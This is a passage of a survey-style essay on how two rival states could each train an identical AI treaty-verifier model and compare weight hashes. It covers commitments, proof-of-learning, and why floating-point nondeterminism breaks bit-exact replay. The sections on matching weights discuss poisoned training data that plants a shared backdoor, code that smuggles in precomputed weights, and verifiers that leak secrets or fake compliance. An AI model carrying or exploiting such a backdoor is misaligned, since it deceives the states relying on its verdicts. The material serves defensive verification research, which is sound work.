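# Reproducible training of an AI treaty verifier by two rival states

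## What the two states would do, and what a match would prove

Reproducible training is a way for two rival states to produce one AI model that both can rely on to check compliance with a treaty. Each state trains the model on its own computers from the same agreed inputs, and the two then compare the results. If every bit matches, neither state has to trust the other's account of how the model was trained.

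Suppose the treaty limits the training of large AI models. A data centre's logs record which programs ran on which chips and for how long, so they would be strong evidence of whether the data centre kept to the limit. They would also reveal information unrelated to the treaty, such as military work or the design of a company's next product. Instead of showing inspectors the logs, the two states therefore have a verifier model read them inside the data centre and output only "compliant" or "not compliant". The host state is the state whose logs the model reads, and the inspecting state is the state that relies on the verdict. In a mutual treaty, each state has both roles.

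The difficulty is who trains the model, because a host state could train it to report one kind of violation as compliant, and an inspecting state could train it to leak secrets. For example, if the model answers "not compliant" whenever a certain weapons project appears in the logs, the inspecting state learns of the project from an output that the treaty permits.

### Certification and authentication

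The same two worries arise when nuclear inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead component without learning the warhead's design. Arms-control engineers call the host's side of the problem certification and the inspecting side's authentication. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines both terms. Certification is how the host becomes confident that the equipment is safe in its buildings and reveals no secrets beyond what the agreement covers. Authentication is how the inspecting side becomes confident that the equipment gives true and complete data and that nobody has altered it to fake compliance. Both require the equipment to do what the parties agreed and nothing else. The terms developed around hardware, but *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge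 Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) applies them to the whole measurement system, which would include a model.

Either demand alone is fairly easy to meet. Meeting both at once is hard because each party wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012).

The usual answer is an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only pass or fail. Britain and Norway began to develop one together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a device with a germanium detector, which recorded the energies of gamma rays from a sealed container, and an electronic unit, which checked whether those energies fitted the declared material. The device showed a green light if they did, and a red light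 if the material was absent or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted the data. Because inspectors would see only a coloured light, the two governments thought it essential to design the device jointly, and each country built its own prototype from that design. The inspectors could also ask the host to replace modules, and could then take apart the ones removed. Both prototypes worked in an exercise in June 2009, with a cobalt-60 source in place of a real weapon component.

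A second working paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), reports that the device could tell in a laboratory whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. The team had written its software twice, in a high-level language and in assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. The two governments still called the device a research tool. They also wrote that states may trust each other very little and still have high confidence in their own ability to notice cheating, which applies equally to rivals verifying an AI treaty.

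The two states could design an AI model jointly and each build a copy in their own country, as with the barrier, but they could not check the model by reading its software. Engineers on either side can follow the barrier's program line by line, whereas a trained model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. There may be billions of them, and nobody can read them like a program. MacArthur and colleagues hold that neither party may put a "black box" into the design, meaning any element that the other does not fully see and understand. Weights that a rival has trained are a black box by this definition. However, both sides can read the list of things that went into the training, and if the weights follow from that list by calculation alone, each state can do the calculation for itself.

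### Training as a calculation

A model is a fixed formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. The simplest model has a single weight, *w*, and predicts an answer by multiplying its input by *w*. Suppose *w* starts at 0.5 and the first training example has the input 2 and the right answer 3. The model predicts 1, so its error is −2 and its squared error is 4. The gradient is the rate at which the squared error changes as *w* changes, which here is 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8. Because the gradient is negative, increasing *w* slightly reduces the squared error. Training moves *w* a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9, which raises the prediction to 1.8 and lowers the squared error to 1.44. Anyone who does the same calculation from the same starting weight also gets 0.9.

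Real training repeats this for all the weights at once. The computer takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients, updates every weight and goes on to the next batch. Most training programs also keep an optimizer state, such as running averages of past gradients, which affects the size of each update. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one step as a function:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

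Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for the optimizer state and *d* for the batch. Each step takes the previous step's output as input, so the whole run is one function that maps the training recipe (the data and their order, the code, the architecture, the settings, the starting weights and the seeds) to the final weights.

The recipe includes seeds because a training program usually draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the data. It does both with a pseudo-random generator, whose output looks random but depends entirely on one starting number, the seed. Two computers with the same generator and seed shuffle the data in the same way.

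Programs also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state at chosen points. Since a step depends only on its inputs, anyone who has a checkpoint and the next batches can replay that part of the run without starting over. This is true mathematically, but real chips may round differently and add numbers in different orders, so two honest runs of the same recipe can gradually diverge.

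### The scheme

The two states need a way to compare very large files and a way to commit to an answer before disclosing it. They can compare files by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of the file changes. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, but its hash under the common SHA-256 standard takes up only 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

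A state can use a commitment to fix its answer in advance. It hashes the answer together with a secret random number and publishes the resulting hash. The other side learns nothing about the answer from this hash. Later the state reveals the answer and the random number, and anyone can hash them again to confirm that the state has not changed its answer.

With these tools the procedure would run as follows.

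1. **Agree the recipe.** Experts from both states go through the data, the code and the settings, and either side can refuse any item. They also settle software versions and, if the arithmetic requires it, the type of chip.
2. **Commit to the recipe by hash.** Each state hashes its own copy of every file, and the two exchange and sign the list. After this nobody can swap a file unnoticed.
3. **Fix the randomness.** The states generate the seeds jointly, and only now, so that neither could have picked the data to suit a seed it already knew.
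4. **Train separately.** Each state runs the recipe on its own machines with its own staff. It saves checkpoints at agreed steps and keeps a hash of each.
5. **Exchange commitments to the final weights.** Each state hashes its weights, adds its name and a secret random number, hashes the whole again and hands over the result.
6. **Reveal and compare.** Both states disclose the hash of their weights and the random number. If the hashes differ, the states go down their lists of checkpoint hashes to the first disagreement and replay only the stretch just before it.
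7. **Install the matched copy.** The host state loads the weights onto a machine beside the logs, and the inspecting state confirms that the file on that machine has the matched hash.

Step 5 includes a random number because the two states' answers should match, and if the states published only the hashes of their weights, the second to publish could copy the first. The name closes a smaller loophole. Without it, a state could copy the other's entire commitment and later repeat the other's disclosure.

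The protection against copying is for cases where somebody has cheated or cut corners, since an honest state already knows from its own run what the weights should be. If the inspecting state published its plain hash first, a contractor in the host state who had skipped the expensive training could report the same hash. The host would then install, unchecked, whatever the inspecting state had made. If the host state had departed from the recipe and saw that its hash was different, it could drop its own result and claim the other's, leaving no trace of the attempt. Once both commitments are on record, the contractor has nothing to copy and the host cannot withdraw its result. The commitment does not prove that a state did the work. A government whose spies had stolen the rival's weights before step 5 could commit to them without training anything, though it would mostly be cheating itself.

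*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for policing large training runs, offers a precedent for committing first and revealing later. The developer first hands over only hashes of its training records. Later, it supplies the records themselves inside a computing cluster that both sides trust, and they must match the hashes. Only the developer makes a commitment, because it is the only party training a model.

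Step 7 is difficult because the host state runs the model on its own hardware. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, would have the trust send the hash of the approved weights to the company that rents out the computers, and that company would refuse to run anything else. This method fails when the developer uses its own hardware. A method from warhead inspection would partly solve the problem. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the host certify several identical machines, and that the inspecting side then pick one at random for the inspection and another to take home and examine. A host that wanted to tamper with the machine in use would have to guess which one would be picked, or tamper with all of them and risk discovery. The weights don't need these precautions, because both states already have them and they contain none of the host's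 secrets.

### What a match proves

The host ran the recipe on machines it trusts, so it knows which weights the recipe gives. Because the inspecting state's weights have the same hash, they are the same weights, and the host can accept that copy as readily as its own. The inspecting state can accept the host's copy for the same reason. Each state can therefore trust the one copy that both will use, because it matches the result of its own run.

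Secret departures from the recipe show up because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If one state adds a single undeclared example, the gradient changes at that step and the change carries into all later steps, so the final files differ. If rounding erases the effect, the final weights are the agreed ones and the extra example did no harm.

A match shows that the weights follow from the agreed recipe, unless the two sides have colluded or share a fault. The states, or well-placed people in both, could agree to depart from the recipe in the same way, perhaps to deceive third countries that rely on the treaty. If the two sides use the same compiler or chips from the same maker, one defect could also give both the same wrong weights.

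A match would not show that the recipe is harmless. Brotz separates two ways of checking treaty equipment. In an exact comparison, the inspector checks the equipment against a copy that everybody already trusts and rejects it if any bit differs. Where no such copy exists, the inspector needs a functional comparison, which means working out what the equipment does and checking that against the requirements. Matching weights pass an exact comparison with each other, but nobody has put either copy through a functional one. In Brotz's framework, trust starts from the agreed requirements and passes in stages to the design, the source code and the compiled program. For a verifier model, the stages would be requirements, recipe and weights, and a match checks only that the weights follow from the recipe. The experts of step 1 still have to judge whether the recipe meets the requirements, and Brotz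 warns that functional comparison leaves room for doubt and often lacks tools.

An adversary would target that stage. If one state has planted poisoned examples in the agreed data and the other has missed them, both will train a verifier with the same backdoor, and the hashes will match. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises the more general risk that rivals who develop verification tools together may use the opportunity to build in a way to fake compliance.

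A match also doesn't show that the model is accurate. If the training data include few examples of a certain kind of violation, both copies will miss it. The states would have to measure how often the model detects violations and how often it reports one that didn't happen, as the British and Norwegian team did when it tested its barrier on standard plutonium samples. The model would still depend on data from the host, so forged logs would defeat it even if it were perfectly reproduced. Norway and the United Kingdom describe a similar problem in a 2010 exercise, where the inspectors knew so little about the host's building that they could not rule out a faked measurement.

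### The nearest published proposals

There is no known published proposal for this exact scheme, in which two rival states each train the same verifier model and compare the weights. The scheme combines existing parts.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the idea of the verifier model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they call it "AI-powered zero-knowledge work". An AI does a large amount of work on sensitive data and outputs only a result that is safe to share. They rate its feasibility as medium, one to four years away, and warn that a model capable enough for a task may not be trustworthy enough for it. They suggest re-running part of a model's training to check how it was made. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that the states run sensitive computations in a shared data centre that both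 have verified. Both sides would then have to trust the same hardware. Training separately avoids this until the matched copy has to run somewhere. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes an information barrier that divides the work between the parties instead of duplicating it. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secrets, and the inspecting party supplies the program that runs on it.

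*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes how a developer can use saved checkpoints to prove that a model was trained on the data the developer claims. In Liu and Sharma's method, the trainer records a fingerprint of every training step and then replays a random sample of the steps. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates whether a model was generated as claimed from whether the declared model, data and code have the required properties. Matching weights would answer only the first question.

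The most recent related work is Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which includes a short list of claims that states might want to verify. Amodo, a hardware firm, wrote it after leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government, on 28 July 2026, to support work on verification tools. One claim on the list is that training is following agreed code and data. A match would support the same claim, but Amodo does not describe two states that each do the training.

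In most of these proposals, one party trains the model and another checks part of the work, largely because full retraining is expensive. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* argues that a government that audited by full retraining would need as much computing power as all the AI developers combined. That objection concerns auditing a whole industry, whereas two states that want a single verifier model would each have to pay for only one training run.

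## Five views on whether matching weights can create trust

Researchers have given reasons for at least five answers to whether matching weights would let two rivals trust the same verifier model. Most were not writing about treaties. Many work on outsourced computing, where a customer pays another company to train a model and wants to know whether it did so honestly. Others study how attackers corrupt models or how scientists can trust each other's results. Several of the arguments below therefore apply to rival states only by extension.

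### Exact retraining works

Two honest runs of the same recipe can produce different weights because chips round their results, and a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions. Some computer scientists regard this hardware nondeterminism as a fault that engineers can remove. Training is all arithmetic, they reason, so if the recipe, the rounding and the order of operations are fixed, two honest runs will produce the same weights. Any difference would then have to come from an error or from cheating, and comparing hashes of the weights would reveal it.

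Two groups have built tools on this principle. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has one party record how it rounded certain results so that the other can round them the same way. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every chip add numbers in the same order. Exact matching also helps settle disputes in both systems. Once the checkpoint hashes show where two runs first diverged, a judge repeats only a small piece of the work to see who is wrong.

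Both papers are about outsourced computing. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an education start-up that pays a company to train a language model and later asks an auditor to retrain it. In *Verde*, a client gives the same job to several companies and gets the right result if at least one of them is honest. That guarantee would suit two rival states, since each can ensure its own honesty. However, a client can judge disputes between its contractors, and nobody has that authority over two states. They might manage without a judge, because *Verde* narrows a dispute to a single operation, which both states could repeat in front of each other.

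### A near match is enough

Controlling every rounding and addition takes effort and can slow training. Proof of learning, an earlier idea that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, also without treaties in mind, avoids this. The trainer saves checkpoints, and a verifier replays some of the stretches between them and accepts the result if it is close enough to what the trainer saved.

The argument rests on two premises. The first is that honest replays of the same stretch of training differ only by a small amount, which the parties can measure in advance. The second is that training on other data, or in some other way, changes the weights by clearly more than that. If both hold, the parties can set a tolerance between the two amounts that will pass honest runs and fail dishonest ones. They can also keep using ordinary chips and the fastest available software.

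The first premise is more plausible for a short stretch of training than for a whole run. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking whether a claimed training run is genuine, treats a few steps as reproducible, apart from rounding differences, if they start from a committed checkpoint and use committed batches. Over a whole run, these differences can build up. Two states relying on a near match would therefore do better to replay short stretches from each other's checkpoints than to compare only the final weights.

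They would also have to agree on the tolerance, and a state that planned to cheat would argue for a wide one. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking companies that sell training, fixes the tolerance before the company starts work. It assumes that somebody calibrated the tolerance honestly and that a committee with an honest majority will confirm this. Two rivals alone cannot form such a committee, because if one cheats, the honest members are no longer a majority.

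### Full retraining is wasteful

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* adapts proof of learning to international agreements. Shavit assumes that a state may want to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply, so inspectors don't have to check everything. The trainer commits to its records before inspectors choose which entries to check, so any false entry might be caught, and checking more entries makes that more likely. Random replay can therefore deter cheating at much less than the cost of retraining the model.

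Liu and Sharma reach a similar conclusion from a problem in science. Researchers publish far more machine-learning papers than anyone can reproduce, and at present a reader who doubts a result has to pay to repeat the training. Liu and Sharma want the burden of proof to fall on the trainer, who would record evidence during the run that others could check cheaply. They do not discuss states, but two states could divide the work in the same way, with one training the verifier and the other checking the evidence.

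Cryptography might reduce the checker's work further. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret data behind it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose that the trainer prove randomly chosen parts of a run this way, with future international agreements in mind. They argue that the means of verifying AI training must exist before negotiations begin, because the credibility of past agreements has usually depended on the verification arrangements negotiated with them.

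Much of this work is meant to keep the trainer's data and model design secret. The two states have no such secrets in the recipe for a joint verifier, so partial checking would mainly save them computation. They may still need exact arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require bit-identical replay because the checker could not otherwise reproduce the values the trainer committed to.

Scher and Thiergart, who also write about treaties, doubt that inspectors could ever know that the trainer's record is the only one that could have led to the weights. This is less of a problem for a joint verifier, because the agreed recipe leaves the trainer little room to invent another history afterwards. But the checking state gives up its own copy and has to accept weights that its rival made, relying on a low probability that cheating went unnoticed.

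### A match answers the wrong question

A sceptic could accept that exact retraining works and is cheap but still distrust the verifier, because matching weights cannot reveal an attack already in the training recipe. Examining the finished model may not reveal the attack either, since some backdoors may be impossible to find that way. Better matching also makes the recipe a more attractive target, because any later change would be detected.

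This argument is an inference from research on data poisoning and undetectable backdoors, which concerns model security, not treaties. Researchers who study outsourced computing have less reason to make it. Srivastava and colleagues name poisoning and backdoors as dangers, but they assume the attacker is the company that does the training. That company can do harm only by departing from the recipe, which the client chose and trusts, whereas in a treaty the possible attacker helped write the recipe.

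*ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing outsourced training, illustrates the difference. In one of its simulated attacks, the committed data is already poisoned. This attack is a negative control, so a working audit should raise no alarm.

Among writers on treaties, Baker and colleagues come closest to the sceptic's argument. They warn that a state could submit "training" code that only copies in weights the state had computed earlier and hidden in the data. An exact replay would produce the same weights every time. They conclude that the parties may have to examine the code and the data as well as replay the run.

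The sceptic's case is stronger the more likely that examination is to fail. The rival can inspect the whole recipe before agreeing to it, and it keeps a copy. If a state planted poisoned examples, better tools might find them in that copy years later. That risk could deter a cautious government, but discovery would help the rival little if the backdoor had already served its purpose.

### The states should not share a model

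In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a way for rival states to check how each uses its AI data centres. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya assumes that neither state can establish that a chip made by the other is free of hidden functions, and would therefore have each state distrust any processor it did not make at home, even after an inspection. Each state would also distrust software unless it wrote the software or can prove mathematically that it is correct.

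If nobody can build a machine that both sides trust, each side has to bring its own. Cankaya would place at least three small clusters inside the host's data centre, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. All would receive the same inputs, and the system would compare their outputs before anything left the room. If a compromised cluster falsified its output or tried to use it to leak a secret, that output would differ from the others. Shavit's proposal and Scher and Thiergart's, by contrast, rely at some point on a computing facility that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart concede that mutual confidence in existing chips would be hard to gain.

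Cankaya does not say that states should refuse to share a model, and leaves open which inspection software the clusters would run. It is also unclear whether a jointly trained verifier would satisfy Cankaya's rule for software, because each state computes the weights at home but from data and code that its rival helped to choose. Someone who thinks this gives the rival too much influence could extend the principle from chips to models. Each state would then train a verifier on data it chose itself, and the clusters would compare the verdicts. A backdoor that one state planted would affect only that state's model.

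Two independently trained models will sometimes disagree about honest evidence. Cankaya's comparison requires identical outputs, so each disagreement would hold up the inspection. The inspecting state might also learn something about the evidence from the disagreement, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in a room where the rival's programmable devices handle secret data.

### The objection about the software stack

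Cankaya's clusters also have to repeat computations exactly, and a commenter on the forum version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected to this requirement. The commenter argued that exact replay depends on the whole software stack, from the mathematical libraries to the programs that load data and pass results between chips, and that a single nondeterministic component is enough to break it. Some operations have no deterministic version, and vendors do not let others change much of the code. Any update may silently undo the work, so the operator must either freeze everything or keep retesting indefinitely. The commenter called this "a stack-wide re-engineering nightmare" and expected serious work to move to computers outside the scheme.

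Cankaya replied that running a trained model is normally deterministic if conditions stay fixed, except in operations where parts of a chip race to update the same number. Cankaya had tested this for *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), and added that developers already want determinism because it makes training more stable. The commenter accepted the point about running models but not about training them, because determinism is not the default in training and each step depends on the one before. In the commenter's opinion, this dependence rules out spot checks that use little compute.

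The last claim is too strong, since a saved checkpoint supplies everything a later step depends on, and both Shavit's proposal and Liu and Sharma's use checkpoints or saved states in this way. The rest of the objection is serious for a regime that covers every program in a country's data centres, but less serious for a single verifier model. The two states would freeze the software stack for one training run, which the recipe already requires, and no commercial user would have a reason to leave. They would still have to replace any operation that cannot be made deterministic and deal with closed vendor code, and they would have to repeat some of this work whenever they retrained the verifier.

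A mismatch would also do more harm between rivals than between a client and a contractor. Cankaya points out that cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit could each cause one, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which did. An agreement would soon collapse if the states treated every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would mean it deterred nobody from cheating.

### The questions that divide the views

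The disagreements come down to five questions.

1. **Can the bits match?** If different machines cannot produce identical weights, exact retraining fails. The zero-knowledge proposal and Cankaya's cross-checks would be in trouble too, because both need exact replay.
2. **What does a tolerance let through?** A near match is useful only if the margin that honest rounding requires is too narrow to hide a backdoor.
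3. **What does checking cost?** Partial checking is attractive when retraining is expensive. If a verifier model is small enough for both states to train it in full, they have little reason to settle for samples.
4. **Can the recipe be trusted?** Even a perfect match is of little use if one state can hide an attack in the data or code and the other cannot find it.
5. **Can a hidden fault be contained?** If the machines around the verifier can limit the harm a backdoor does, the states could accept a model that they are unable to clear completely. Otherwise the case for separate models becomes stronger.

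## Whether different machines can produce identical weights

Ordinary training software gives different weights on different types of chip, even when both sides follow the training recipe exactly. Researchers have found several ways to remove the differences. In one of the largest tests, chips from two manufacturers trained a language model with eight billion weights for 200 steps, and the results matched in every bit. Each method slows training, needs more storage or limits the kinds of arithmetic that can be used.

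### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most of the numbers used in training in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) even when the computer rounds every result correctly.

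The same thing happens in the formats that real chips use. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in FP32, the standard 32-bit format, which keeps about seven significant digits. Adding them in that order gives about 23.3828144, while adding 0.2 before the long number gives 23.3828125. The gap is only two millionths, but it widens if the program then rounds the total to a 16-bit format. The nearest 16-bit numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625, and the halfway point between them is exactly 23.3828125. The first total is just above that point, so it rounds up. The second is exactly on it and rounds down under the standard rule for ties. The results are now about 0.016 apart, roughly 8,000 times the original gap.

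Training consists largely of such sums. Each output of a neural network layer may be the sum of thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most training, divides the work among thousands of threads that run at once. GPU models differ in the number and size of their compute units, so programs divide the same sum differently on each. Threads also wait for data for varying lengths of time. In some kernels (GPU programs that each perform a single operation), each thread adds its part to the total as soon as the part is ready, so the order of the additions can change between runs on the same chip. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *CertiSum* that training software often chooses among several kernels for the same operation, partly by timing them on the machine. If the choice changes, the order of the additions may change too.

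Chips differ in more than the order of their additions. Researchers at Gensyn, a company that also helped to develop Verde, wanted to train a language model that anyone could check on ordinary hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other differences that they had to remove. Some programs calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in a single instruction that rounds once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0.0001 with one rounding and to 0 with two. Apple's GPUs also treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, whereas NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. Dividing by a whole number can also give different last bits, because an ordinary processor divides while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal.

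Agreeing on a seed does not guarantee the same random numbers either. Ordinary processors, NVIDIA's GPUs and Apple's GPUs each have their own generator, so one seed leads to different numbers on each kind of chip. Srivastava and colleagues found that random numbers can also differ between NVIDIA GPUs. In their tests, PyTorch, a widely used training library, produced the same numbers on five GPU types when generating up to 40,960 at a time. At 40,961, one older GPU's numbers differed from the rest, and at 69,633 a second GPU's did too. The training recipe therefore has to specify the seed, the generator and how the generator produces long lists of numbers.

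Software updates can also cause differences, since a new library version may contain new kernels. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models reason, reports small differences in models' internal values across three generations of NVIDIA graphics cards and several library versions. The differences did not affect the study's conclusions, which rest on relative comparisons, but they would have made any hash comparison fail.

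A large run adds another problem, because each GPU computes gradients for its own share of the batch and the GPUs must then add them together. The communication library sets the order of addition based on message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout, so states with 48 and 64 GPUs would generally get different totals. Donaghy and colleagues found that when a single device added the same gradients, its total matched the library's to about one part in a hundred billion, but not in every bit. Ordinary data-loading programs cause a larger discrepancy, because they divide the training examples according to the number of GPUs. Two states with different clusters could therefore train on the same data in different batches without noticing.

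### How a small difference grows

Because each training step builds on the last, a small difference can grow. If every step enlarged it by 1%, a difference of one part in ten million would be as large as the weight itself after about 1,600 steps. Real training is less regular, and rounding to a coarse format can enlarge a difference suddenly, as in the 16-bit example.

Rhyner and colleagues measured how far training runs on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs diverge. Using standard software, they further trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with eight billion weights, in MXFP4, a format that stores each number in about four bits. The runs started from identical weights and used the same data in the same order, but their loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, differed from the first step. The median gap was 0.75% on educational web text and 1.19% on source code, and the largest gaps were 13.34%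 and 20.10%, respectively.

Changing the number of GPUs had a similar effect even when all of them were made by AMD. In a second test, one run stayed on a single GPU while another moved to four after 40 steps. The losses were identical until the move, differed at step 41 and were later up to 4.2% apart. Control runs that stopped and resumed at the same points on one GPU stayed identical to the original, so saving and reloading the model did not cause the difference.

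Lower-precision formats make training cheaper but harder to reproduce, because results depend more on how the work is divided among GPUs. When Rhyner and colleagues split the model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens (words or parts of words) changed in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training.

Models trained on different GPUs can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree on individual predictions. Srivastava and colleagues found that, on their measure, the weights of two models were 1.1 apart when only the type of GPU differed and 133.2 apart when the order of the training data differed. However, even a tiny difference in the weights changes the hash, so two states that compare hashes would see a mismatch in either case.

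### Repeating a run and matching another chip

Most training libraries offer a deterministic mode, which makes a program give the same result each time it runs on the same machine, but not necessarily on a different one. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but got different models when they used the same software, seed and deterministic settings on two other types.

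Making a run repeatable on one type of chip slows training by an amount that depends on the software. Srivastava and colleagues cite several older studies, including one by Zhuang and colleagues from 2021, as showing that enforcing a fixed order of additions slows training significantly. The slowdown may be smaller now. Rhyner and colleagues cite a figure of only 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for large training runs, but in their own tests on AMD chips, PyTorch's deterministic mode made 16-bit training noticeably slower.

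A third property falls between these two: getting the same result when the number of GPUs changes or when they divide the work differently. Which of the three properties two states need depends on how their machines differ. If they own the same chips in the same arrangement, each only needs to be able to repeat a run. If one has a larger cluster, the result must not depend on how the GPUs divide the work. If the chips come from different makers, the result must be the same on either chip.

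### Identical chips and frozen software

The simplest remedy is for both states to buy the same model of GPU, connect the same number of them in the same way and install identical copies of all the software. They also turn on deterministic mode and stop the software from choosing kernels by timing them. Rhyner and colleagues confirmed that this can work on a small scale when a second run on the same two GPUs reproduced the first bit for bit, in both BF16 and MXFP4.

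The arrangement is fragile, however. If a GPU fails, the state has to replace it with one of the same type, because continuing with fewer GPUs could change the order of the additions. Either state may also want to replay the run years later, after the maker has stopped selling that chip, so both would have to keep spare machines and old software.

The greater obstacle for rival states may be political. At least one state would probably have to train on chips it did not make, which would violate Cankaya's rule of distrusting every foreign processor.

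### A fixed order of operations

If the two states use different chips, they can make the chips add numbers in the same order. RepDL, a library that Microsoft published in 2023, was the first open-source software to do this for neural networks, as far as Arun and colleagues know. They adopted the approach in RepOps, the library they wrote for Verde, and extended it to modern language models.

Their treatment of matrix multiplication shows how it works. To multiply a matrix *A* by a matrix *B*, a computer has to work out many separate sums. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the result is

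C_ij = A_i1 × B_1j + A_i2 × B_2j + … + A_iK × B_Kj

No entry depends on any other, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once and finish them in any order. RepOps fixes only the order of the *K* additions within each entry, which one thread carries out in sequence. A larger GPU computes more entries at a time, but it adds the terms within each entry in the same order as a smaller one.

Standard kernels are faster partly because they also split up the additions within an entry. The slowdown from not doing this is largest for small matrices, which have too few entries to keep a GPU busy. Arun and colleagues report that RepOps took about three times as long as the standard software on matrices 256 numbers wide. On matrices more than about a thousand numbers wide, it took roughly 30% to 70% longer, depending on the GPU.

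The slowdown varies more for whole models. Training Llama-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. It took 374% longer on a T4, a smaller GPU with 16 gigabytes. Arun and colleagues attribute the difference to the T4's smaller, slower memory. Training DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, took 312% longer on the A100 and 258% longer on the T4. They had concentrated on the operations that Llama uses, and DistilBERT relies on several others. These tests measured only speed, and the evidence that the results agree comes from RepOps's design and a public demonstration with Llama models on a CPU and a GPU.

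This version of RepOps handles only FP32, because a fixed order of additions gives identical bits only if every chip rounds each addition the same way, and GPUs follow a common standard more consistently in FP32 than in 16-bit formats. It also works only when the whole model trains on one GPU, which rules out most large models.

In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues reported that they had overcome both limits. They used an extended RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Most of its multiplications use 8-bit whole numbers, and the GPUs add the products as 32-bit whole numbers. Whole-number addition involves no rounding, so these sums come out the same in any order. The remaining floating-point sums still need a fixed order.

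The 48 GPUs sat in six machines of eight, and Donaghy and colleagues had to settle how the GPUs would combine their gradients. Within a machine, the GPUs first exchange gradients without adding them, and each GPU then adds, in numerical order, the pieces it received. The six machines combine their totals in pairs, following a fixed pattern. Someone with a single GPU can later repeat the same additions one at a time and should get the same total. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the list of files, so a cluster of any size would process the same batches. The program computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, which avoids the disagreements between generators. Where chips differ in what they can do, they all match the least capable one. For example, every chip treats tiny numbers as zero because Apple's GPUs do.

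OPEN-1B trained 5.2 to 6.8 times more slowly than the same design would have in ordinary PyTorch, and on one machine a reproducible version in BF16 was 12.2 times slower. The whole-number arithmetic also affected what the model learned. Donaghy and colleagues trained a comparison model in BF16 with the same recipe, and the two models' final losses differed by about 0.2, with OPEN-1B's at about 2.6.

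They say that anyone can replay any step of the run on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors (x86 or ARM) or Apple chips, and they have released tools for doing so. But the paper only reports that the engineers used hashes to check the steps that the cluster repeated after the run stopped and restarted, which happened several times. It does not report a replay on any other kind of chip. RepOps is also proprietary. Neither state should accept a training library that it cannot read, so the two would need its full source code or would have to write their own version.

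### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in any order and try to remove the effect afterwards. Both parties compute each layer in a 64-bit format and then round the results to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from two GPUs normally differ only in the last few digits, so rounding should remove the difference.

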